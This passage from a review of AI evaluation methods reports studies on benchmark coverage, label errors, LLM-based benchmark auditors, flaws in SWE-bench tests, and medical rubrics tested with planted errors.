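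The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and its automatic screening may have discarded some relevant papers. The experts mostly assessed how the benchmarks were built, so their answers can't provide a list of missing subjects. Weaknesses in benchmarks matter beyond research because, as Bean and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments that use appropriate benchmarks.

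### Comparing benchmarks with real work

Government job statistics provide a reference that comes from neither a model nor a benchmark. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared these statistics with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting in software or other environments. The benchmarks contained 72,342 tasks, from which the researchers sampled 10,288.

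GPT-5 matched each sampled task to the job families and skills in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Two people checked the matches for 90 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). These figures are generous because a job family or skill counts as covered if even one task matches it.

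Tasks were distributed much more unevenly. Most were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The table shows three fields that had few benchmark tasks, even though people in them do most of their work on computers.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
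| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to describe and check. The tasks also concentrated on finding information and using computers, and rarely involved dealing with other people. Benchmarks with more tasks did not always cover more kinds of work. GDPval's 220 tasks covered 11 job families, while a sample from WebShop, which has 12,251 online shopping tasks, covered only two.

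Employment is only one possible standard. A benchmark meant to test programming doesn't need to match the labour market, and better programming agents could help with other kinds of work. But the mismatch matters when someone uses these benchmarks to predict how well agents will do office work in general.

A benchmark can cover the right subject and still leave out the way people ask for help. *RealSWE* (2026) compared seven coding models on a benchmark's original task descriptions and on more realistic user requests, which often leave out details. All seven completed fewer tasks with the realistic requests, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 19.8 to 15.8 percentage points. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, so the original descriptions had affected the ranking as well as the scores.

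## AI auditors that check benchmark tasks, answers and tests

A benchmark that covers the right subjects can still give misleading scores if its answers are wrong or its tests check the wrong things. These faults are in individual tasks, so an auditor can look for them one task at a time. Researchers first automated the search for errors in labels, the simplest kind of answer.

### Finding wrong labels

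*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. Each prediction must come from a classifier that wasn't trained on that example, because otherwise it might repeat a wrong label it had memorised.

The invented example below has ten photographs. The method's threshold for each label is the average probability that the classifier gave to that label.

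| Label | Probability the classifier gave to that label | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 |

Any photograph with a "dog" probability of at least 0.7 counts as a probable dog, whatever its label. The last photograph labelled "cat" has a 0.9 probability of being a dog, so the method counts it as a mislabelled dog. The one before it has a 0.6 probability of being a dog and 0.4 of being a cat. Both probabilities are below their thresholds, so the method leaves that photograph out of the count, although the classifier would call it a dog. Because each label has its own threshold, the method doesn't count every uncertain cat photograph as mislabelled when the classifier is too confident about dogs.

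The method has now assigned classes to four of the five photographs labelled "cat", three as cats and one as a dog, so it estimates that a quarter of the "cat" labels are wrong, or 1.25 of the five. It finds no cats among the photographs labelled "dog", so its estimate for all ten labels is 12.5%. It then flags about that many examples, starting with those where the classifier scores another label furthest above the given one. The estimate assumes that the chance of each mistake depends only on the true class. Tigers may often get the label "cheetah", for instance, but a blurred tiger must be no more likely to get that label than a clear one.

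*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share was 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 6% in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and 10% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. The true shares may be higher, because nobody checked the labels the method had not flagged.

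False alarms were common. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, from 15% in MNIST to 90% in a set of sound clips. Some false alarms were unusual pictures with correct labels, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit. Deleting flagged examples without checking them could therefore remove rare cases and create a new blind spot.

Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to give the same wrong answer as the label, so the errors favoured the larger models.

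### What a single label hides

Many of these labels were debatable rather than simply wrong. The workers agreed on a single replacement for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet. They thought both the original and suggested labels fitted 597 of the pictures and neither fitted 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598. Disagreement was even more common over film reviews labelled positive or negative, where the workers reached no majority on 552 of 725 errors.

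A single label does not record how much people disagree. Suppose 30 of 50 people think a blurry picture shows a cat and 20 think it shows a dog. If the label is "cat", a model that answers "dog" gets zero, the same as one that answers "lorry". A soft label would keep the 60/40 split, so a benchmark could give partial credit or set the picture aside as ambiguous.

Soft labels require several people to judge every example, and few datasets have them. CIFAR-10H, a version of a well-known set of small photographs, is an exception. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10H by confident learning, which relies on a classifier's confidence, did not closely match the errors people recognised. A classifier's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the judgments of several people.

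### Cross-checking the parts of a task

A task for an AI agent has several parts, which can contradict one another. BenchGuard (Tu et al., April 2026) has a language model compare four of these parts: the instructions, a reference program that produces the expected answer, the scoring script and the setup of the computer the agent works on.

The model audits each task in a single response. It works out what the task requires, then traces the reference program and the scoring script to see whether they match. Next, it looks for essential details missing from the instructions, ignoring anything an agent could find by opening the supplied files. It also checks the setup for problems such as missing software. Finally, it merges duplicates, treating two findings as one if a single repair would resolve both. It gives each finding a severity and a confidence score and cites the supporting evidence.

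Tu and colleagues first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The creators confirmed 12 defects that the audit found, some of which made a task impossible. In one case, the instructions specified ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference program used a different data file. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task become fixed on their own solution and stop noticing the choices they have left unstated.

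An agent's attempt at a task can expose faults that are hard to see in the task itself. For example, a scoring script may not look too strict until it rejects a correct answer that lists the results in a different order. When BenchGuard could also read the programs that agents had written, GPT-5.4 exactly identified 10 of the 12 confirmed defects, up from 7. On BIXBench, the bioinformatics benchmark, the auditors got only short summaries of the attempts, and the effect was mixed. Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 16 of the 24 issues that experts had recorded, up from 11, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8.

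The main BIXBench result comes from audits without those summaries. Five models together found 20 of the 24 issues, or 83.3%, while the best single model found 13. Auditing all 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. The 83.3% depends on which model decides whether a finding matches an issue identified by an expert. When two other models did the matching, the totals were 19 and 17. Of the 24 issues, 21 were missing or ambiguous details in the instructions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models find other kinds of fault.

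Pooling findings from five models also pools their false alarms. The models produced 383 findings, counting repeats, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert's issue. Tu and colleagues judged 24 of the other 272 to be strong candidates for real defects, concentrated in five tasks. By this count, the remaining 248, or 65% of all findings, did not point to a known or likely defect. Most of these were general complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices or requests for information that the agent already had. Sorting the 272 findings took less than an hour, though people who don't know the benchmark might need longer.

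### Auditing 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads a benchmark and locates the files for each task. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then checks those files for faults. It has to imagine giving the task's instructions to five competent developers who can't see the tests. If most of them would produce work that the tests reject, the task has a fault. A hard task with clear instructions does not count as faulty.

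The system audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7% of them and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Major issues were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and most common in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%), where scoring is often more complicated. Auditing cost about 60 cents per task.

These rates call for some caution because the system audits each task separately and can count a shared problem many times. It reported major issues in 115 of the 116 tasks in one safety benchmark and in 195 of the 200 tasks it checked in a medical benchmark. A single flaw in a shared scoring script or a single error that the auditor repeated on every task could produce such figures.

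Reviewers checked precision by examining small samples of the findings by hand. The last row of the table covers Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands. That row includes only findings on tasks that the benchmark's maintainers had not repaired.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issues, 12 prominent benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
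| Minor issues, same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major issues, SWE-bench Verified, with agents' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |
| Issues on seven tasks, Terminal-Bench 2, with agents' attempts | 11 | 73% | 82% |

About one in 11 of the major findings in the first row was therefore a false alarm, or about one in four if findings that are only partly right also count as false alarms. The samples contain no findings from most of the 168 benchmarks, so precision could be quite different on the medical ones, for example.

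Wang and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench 2 to test the auditor's recall. The benchmark's maintainers had independently proposed repairs, which Wang and colleagues divided into 21 issues. The auditor had found 14 of them exactly and another three in part. This is stronger evidence than matching a list compiled for a study, because the maintainers had thought these problems worth fixing.

Removing every flagged task raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Higher scores don't prove that the flags were right, because removing any group of hard tasks would have a similar effect. The auditor could also see which attempts had failed, although agents had passed many of the tasks it flagged.

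Rankings on SWE-bench Verified also changed. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. These moves reflect small score differences, since the systems in fourth to fifteenth place ended up within one percentage point of each other. The change on Terminal-Bench 2 was more substantial. Terminus-KIRA, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, went from seven points behind ForgeCode, running on GPT-5.4, to about one point ahead.

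### Faults that experts miss too

Agreement with experts is a limited test of an auditor because the experts may have missed some of the same faults. Suppose the 50 BIXBench tasks contain 40 faults, and BenchGuard found 20 of the experts' 24 and five others. Its recall would be 25/40, or 63%, and comparing its findings with the experts' list couldn't reveal the 11 faults that both missed. Different models can also miss the same faults, so adding more models doesn't guarantee that every fault will be found.

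Disagreement with experts is just as hard to interpret. In one BIXBench task, the reference program removed two samples that the instructions did not mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not, so the finding counted against BenchGuard in the comparison. A convincing finding can also be wrong. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged a task that asked for official web sources but accepted only someone's personal copy of a model as its source, and the human reviewer rejected the objection.

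Neither study gives a false-alarm rate. Calculating one requires a set of tasks known to be sound, and Wang and colleagues note that such sets are extremely scarce.

Both systems can find gaps within a task. For example, Auto Benchmark Audit found that a task asked for three researchers with a particular speciality, but the scoring script checked only two of the names and accepted anyone called Lei Zhang as one of them. Neither system is designed to detect that a whole kind of task is missing. An auditor that reads one task at a time could approve everything in SWE-Bench without detecting that none of its projects is a compiler or a security tool. Finding that gap requires comparing the whole benchmark with a reference, such as a list of concepts or occupations.

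### What engineers found in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a problem reported in an open-source software project. The agent sees the report and the code from before the repair. It then writes a patch, a set of code changes that must pass tests the agent can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the ones that seemed sound. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

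OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. That is 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound.

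In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for instance, called a function named "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One of these tasks described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

Auto Benchmark Audit found fewer problems when it read only the task files. It flagged 57 of the 500 tasks, 21 of them for major issues. It must therefore have missed at least 25 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. Wang and colleagues report that the auditor generally finds more major issues when it can also read agents' attempts.

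OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required an option that the instructions didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. A model can therefore pass a faulty test from memory when a more capable model that hasn't seen the answer would fail.

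Starting with tasks that a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but a poor way to find tests that accept incorrect work, because the model will appear to have solved those tasks. A later audit suggests that AI reviewers are also less likely than people to notice tests that accept incorrect work. OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then examined its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken.

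The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Even the engineers' figure may be too low, because they saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked instead at patches that had passed. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

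Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores on average, compared with 35 points before it.

Many of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's coding standards, which the tests did not measure. Others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. These failures are evidence of more serious gaps in the tests, which were supposed to catch them.

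The comparison is better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

METR found little sign of the opposite error. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which chose tasks that a model had trouble solving. An overly strict test also has no visible effect until it rejects a correct patch, and many of the failed patches may have been wrong.

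## Medical rubrics tested with planted errors

A computer can test a software patch by running it, but somebody has to read medical advice to judge it. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, gives this job to a language model with a rubric. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each, with negative points for content that a response should avoid. The grader, GPT-4.1, decides separately whether a response meets each criterion. The score is then:

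score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a rubric awards 8 points for advising urgent care and 4 for asking when the pain began, and deducts 6 for recommending aspirin. A response that advises urgent care but also recommends aspirin scores (8 − 6)/12, or 17%. If it recommended some other unsafe drug instead, it would score 8/12, or 67%, because no criterion covers that drug.

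About 86% of the criteria in HealthBench each apply to only one question, and the rest come from 34 general criteria shared by many questions. Most of HealthBench's criteria reward good content. Of those that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused to grade Google's AI summaries of medical information, only 30% described content to avoid.

Whether a response meets one of the shared criteria is often debatable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians who graded the same response against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

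HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 tasks based on clinicians' own queries, with an average of about two criteria each, compared with 11 in HealthBench. *Position* (2026) compared those criteria with medical guidelines and found support for 89% of the clinical ones. However, *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that one model classed 65% of the criteria as misaligned or too rigid, although such rates varied substantially with the model used. Both studies looked for faults in existing criteria, so they couldn't detect missing ones.

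### An early test of AI judges

Planting flaws in good answers is an older method. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage the answers in 22 ways, such as changing 1987 to 1887 or skipping part of the task. Students checked the results. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 had harmless changes, mostly rewordings, to test for false alarms. On average, the five models used as judges missed more than half of the flaws.

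A general rubric made GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive to both factual errors and harmless changes when it judged single answers. When it scored an answer and explained its score without a rubric, it failed to lower the score for 54% of the factual errors, compared with 73% with the rubric. The share of harmless changes it left unpenalised also rose, from 71% to 96%. The rubric's three-point scale may have contributed, since a five-point scale did slightly better.

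Judges did much better when they had the original answer for comparison. GPT-4 Turbo then gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to 1% of them, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewordings, so it was marking down nearly everything. These models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges. The study also used general rubrics rather than criteria written by experts for each question.

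### Thirteen kinds of error

Farrow and colleagues applied the method to the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. They used 500 questions from HealthBench, nearly all of HealthBench Professional, and 521 English questions from LiveMedBench, which collects clinical cases from the web.

OpenAI's o3 model first answered each question. Two other models then each selected which of 13 error types could fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that discusses medication. If both selected a type, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite planted one error of that type without access to the rubric and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

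Each altered answer then had to pass two checks. A program checked that the edit was small enough, which for a dosage error meant replacing no more than six tokens. An AI judge checked that the answer contained only the intended error, that the error could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally. The model had one chance to fix an edit that failed.

One worked example in the model's instructions shortens a course of blood thinners from three months to three weeks. The answer also has the doctor review the patient at three months, so the model has to change that too. Otherwise, a grader might notice the contradiction without knowing how long the treatment should last.

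Earlier work had used an easier test. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) checked their automatically written rubrics with errors written to contradict the criteria. This can show whether a criterion works, but it can't reveal missing criteria, because an existing criterion already covers each error.

Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist reviewed 117 of the planted errors. Two of them reviewed each error, with the changed text highlighted. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer answered yes when asked whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

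In one pair, the original answer suggested paracetamol or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection and the altered one suggested aspirin. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can harm children. They disagreed about an answer on hair transplants that cited an invented study for a correct statistic. One thought this would not change the patient's care, and the other thought the false evidence might persuade the patient to have the operation.

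Most of the disagreement was about four types of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. These add to an answer or change its tone without directly contradicting it. For the other nine types, reviewers answered yes in 87% of reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs. The sample contained no harmless edits, so it can't show how often reviewers would object to them.

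### Most errors left the score unchanged

The commonest result on all three benchmarks was a tie. In the last column of the table, 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher (%) | Tied (%) | Altered answer scored higher (%) | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1 | 57.7 | 11.2 | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0 | 89.2 | 3.7 | 0.516 |

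HealthBench Professional did barely better than chance, probably in part because it has so few criteria per task. Some results in the table are noise. When the researchers regraded the HealthBench pairs on another day with the same model and settings, 13% of them switched between win, tie and loss, though the overall rates hardly changed.

The next table breaks down the HealthBench results by type of error. The second column comes from the clinical review, which included 18 reviews of each type. The last column gives the share of questions that had no question-specific criterion about the content the error changed.

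| Planted error | Reviews that said it could change care (%) | Original scored higher (%) | Tied (%) | No relevant specific criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advising a wait when the patient needs care | 100 | 73 | 24 | 24 |
| Treatment error: advice that contradicts the evidence | 94 | 61 | 34 | 45 |
| Missed contraindication: a treatment unsafe for this patient | 94 | 57 | 39 | 47 |
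| Over-triage: urging emergency care for a minor problem | 72 | 47 | 42 | 47 |
| Omission of a critical step | 94 | 34 | 56 | 35 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78 | 31 | 56 | 41 |
| Overgeneralisation: applying a finding too widely | 67 | 20 | 70 | 64 |
| Dosage error | 100 | 20 | 69 | 72 |
| Additional diagnosis without support | 72 | 19 | 67 | 80 |
| Evidence fabrication: citing an invented source | 50 | 19 | 66 | 95 |
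| Overconfidence | 67 | 18 | 73 | 79 |
| Threshold error: a wrong cut-off for taking action | 100 | 16 | 72 | 88 |
| Failure to seek information (only six pairs) | 56 | 0 | 67 | 33 |

The original scored higher in most pairs for only the first three types. Every reviewer thought the dosage and threshold errors could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics detected neither type reliably. Farrow and colleagues open with one such error, a hundredfold overdose. The safe answer and the dangerous one could both meet a criterion that required only the right drug.

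Fabricated evidence, which reviewers found less serious, accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs. Leaving those pairs out would raise the AUROC only to about 0.62.

HealthBench averages over thousands of answers, so its rankings could still be sound if the errors it misses are about equally common in every model's answers. The study did not test this, but it does show that a high score is poor evidence that a model's answers are free of dangerous errors.

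### What the criteria failed to mention

Farrow and colleagues had three language models label whether each question-specific criterion in HealthBench concerned the content that a planted error had changed. Only 8% of criterion-error pairs were relevant, and two-thirds of the questions had no relevant criterion.

A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that the answer should mention emergency care, and a criterion for this will catch an answer that advises waiting. Threshold errors are harder to catch, because the physician would have to list the correct value of every cut-off an answer might mention. Invented studies are harder still, because nobody can list them in advance.

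A relevant criterion doesn't guarantee detection. For planted omissions, 35% of questions lacked a relevant criterion, but 56% of pairs tied. Across all error types, relevant criteria scored individually had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.51 for irrelevant ones. A criterion may concern the right passage without naming the detail that changed. And if the original answer already failed a criterion, a planted error can't lower its score on that criterion.

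Adding criteria did not solve the problem. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the extra criteria sometimes favored the original and sometimes the version with the planted error. When the two scores differed, the original scored higher 88% of the time on questions with the fewest criteria (two to six) and 68% of the time on those with the most (16 to 31). The AUROC was about 0.57 for the first group, 0.60 for the second and slightly higher for questions in between.

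Some of the missed errors are due to the grader. Farrow and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs, with errors planted by a different model. The AUROC was 0.61 with GPT-4.1, 0.62 with GLM 5.2 and 0.66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For unsupported additional diagnoses, GPT-4.1 was close to chance at 0.51, while Gemini reached 0.78 with the same rubrics. Stronger graders may therefore miss fewer errors, but none of the three scored the original higher in most pairs.

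Rubric grading seems to have a general weakness with text added to an otherwise unchanged answer. Tests with *RubricRobustness*, a 2026 tool that damages answers and checks whether their scores fall, showed that graders reliably caught statements with reversed meanings but often failed to penalise irrelevant padding. Padding leaves all the rewarded content in place, so the score should fall only if a criterion penalises padding.

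Longer answers may also make errors harder to detect. The researchers planted errors in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B as well, a weaker medical model whose typical answer was less than half as long as o3's. The AUROC was 0.66 for its answers and 0.61 for o3's. Length explained roughly two-fifths of the difference between the models in how often the original answer scored higher than the version with the planted error.

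### Specific and general criteria

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric on the same set of errors. The errors came from *MedHallu* (2025), a collection of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one. The researchers removed questions whose correct answers made sense only alongside the original research paper, then used each kind of rubric to grade both answers in 490 pairs.

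The researchers wrote the first rubric, a general list of 12 criteria, and used it for every question. A program called OpenRubrics wrote the second kind separately for each question, but its criteria were meant to be universal principles. Another program, RubricHub, wrote long rubrics full of specific facts. The table gives the paired AUROC with three graders.

| Rubric | Criteria per question | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
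|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general list | 12 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| OpenRubrics | about 8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| RubricHub | about 29 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Results with the general list depended heavily on the grader. A criterion such as "the response must be medically accurate" applies to every error, but the grader has to know the medicine. On the hardest pairs, Qwen3-14B, the smallest of the three graders, preferred the false answer more often than the correct one. RubricHub's rubrics supplied the facts, so Qwen3-14B did almost as well with them as GPT-4.1.

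Writing a rubric for each question was not enough by itself. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the general list, perhaps because the general list included an explicit instruction to look for factual errors. That list's criteria on accuracy and on following medical guidelines accounted for most of its benefit, while those on relevance and completeness contributed little.

To test directly how much facts matter, the researchers removed every RubricHub criterion that someone could settle by looking it up, 79% of the total. On hard pairs with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Removing four-fifths of any rubric would probably create more ties. But among the criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the fact-checking ones were about twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one.

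The researchers gave RubricHub most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A simple program that checked whether the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well as the rubrics. A physician writing criteria for an open-ended question has no such text to work from, so the scores of around 0.8 are optimistic.

Rubric writers therefore face a trade-off. Specific criteria let even a weak grader catch errors that someone foresaw. General criteria can also cover unforeseen errors, but only if the grader knows enough to recognize them, and graders apply these criteria less consistently. In HealthBench, pairs of graders agreed on 88% to 91% of verdicts about question-specific criteria and 71% to 82% of verdicts about shared criteria.

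### Telling the grader what to look for

As a first remedy, Farrow and colleagues turned the 13 error types into criteria, each worth −7 points. GPT-4.1 then checked the 500 original HealthBench answers and the 1,921 altered ones for every error type.

The matching criterion caught 91% of the fabricated evidence, 86% of the unnecessary urgency and 62% of the treatment errors. It caught only 31% of the dosage errors, 17% of the threshold errors and 2% of the omissions. Overall, it caught about 44% of the errors, or 30% without fabricated evidence. These rates are higher than they would be in practice, because the new rubric described exactly the kinds of error that the researchers had planted, and nobody has a complete list of the errors that a model might make.

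Twelve of the 13 criteria flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers. The exception, failure to seek information, flagged about 45% of them, so it was useless for distinguishing original answers from those with planted errors.

The low false-alarm rate for fabricated evidence was misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 40 altered answers with real ones, GPT-4.1 still flagged the evidence as fabricated in 29 of 30 answers that cited studies published after 2024 and in 8 of 10 that cited older ones. Sometimes its stated reason was that a study dated 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. The grader was evidently flagging any detailed citation it did not recognise, and it would have penalised answers for citing genuine research.

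### Checking claims against outside evidence

The second remedy adds a source of facts beyond the rubric and the grader's memory. Farrow and colleagues built a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking system from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 splits an answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, and writes search queries for each. It then uses only the search results to decide whether each claim is supported.

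The researchers tried this on 380 pairs from HealthBench in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. The system picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it flagged about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It caught all 35 pieces of fabricated evidence and about 83% of the dosage errors, two types that rubrics rarely cover.

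However, the same check flagged the original text in 55.3% of the pairs. If half the answers in a collection had a planted error, only about 58% of the system's flags would be on altered answers, so a doctor checking each flag would find many false alarms.

It is unclear how many of those flags on the originals were false alarms. Nobody had verified o3's answers, so some may have contained real errors. But GPT-4.1 was instructed to mark a claim as unsupported whenever the search results did not address it, even if it judged the claim to be true, so many of the flags may reflect poor search results. Clinicians would need to check the flagged claims one by one to settle the question.

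The unverified originals matter less for the main results, because both answers in a pair share any errors o3 made. But the unverified originals and the reliance on planted errors both limit how far the results apply to everyday use. A model's natural mistakes may be more or less obvious than those another model inserts on request, and may not fall under the 13 types.

Fact checking also cannot detect omissions, because a deleted warning leaves no claim to check, so the researchers excluded both omission types from this test. A rubric can include an item requiring that specific warning. The two methods could complement each other, but the researchers did not test a combined score. They also considered MedScore, a more thorough system that checks claims against a medical library, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, more than they could afford to verify.

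## AI judges and facts missing from clinical notes

Fact checking can't detect omissions, but a judge that has the complete original should be able to spot what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this.

### Finding a missing line

Each AbsenceBench task gives a model a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asks for the missing lines. The documents are poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. A short program could solve every task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 14 models tested, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 42%.

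The researchers also asked three of the models to find lines from Harry Potter that had been added to poems and code changes. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores for finding omissions were 56.9 percentage points lower on average. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a Harry Potter line stands out in a poem, while finding a missing line requires comparing the two versions.

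Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that most language models use to draw on earlier text. The model computes a list of numbers, called a key, for each token. To process a new token, it compares a similar list, the query, with all the earlier keys and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens in the shortened version, so no key there corresponds to the gap.

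To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Scores rose by 41.9% on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's went from 66.9% to 83.3%. A row of underscores also raised scores, but by less. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader.

Newer models have nearly solved parts of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, scored 98.6% on the poems and 100% on the number sequences. Models from 2026 probably do about as well on both. On the code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 23% in one reconstruction of the test and 45% in another, so those scores depend heavily on the setup.

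Fu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score on AbsenceBench would not show that a model can notice omissions in ordinary writing. The benchmark deletes whole lines and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a judge comparing a summary with its source has to decide which facts belonged in the summary and recognise them when they are worded differently.

### Building notes with known gaps

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, gives the example of a patient who mentions feeling hot all the time. Leaving this out of the note could lead to a wrong diagnosis. In three published audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

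Companies often check such notes with an AI judge that reads the transcript and the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether these judges detect omissions. The researchers work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend.

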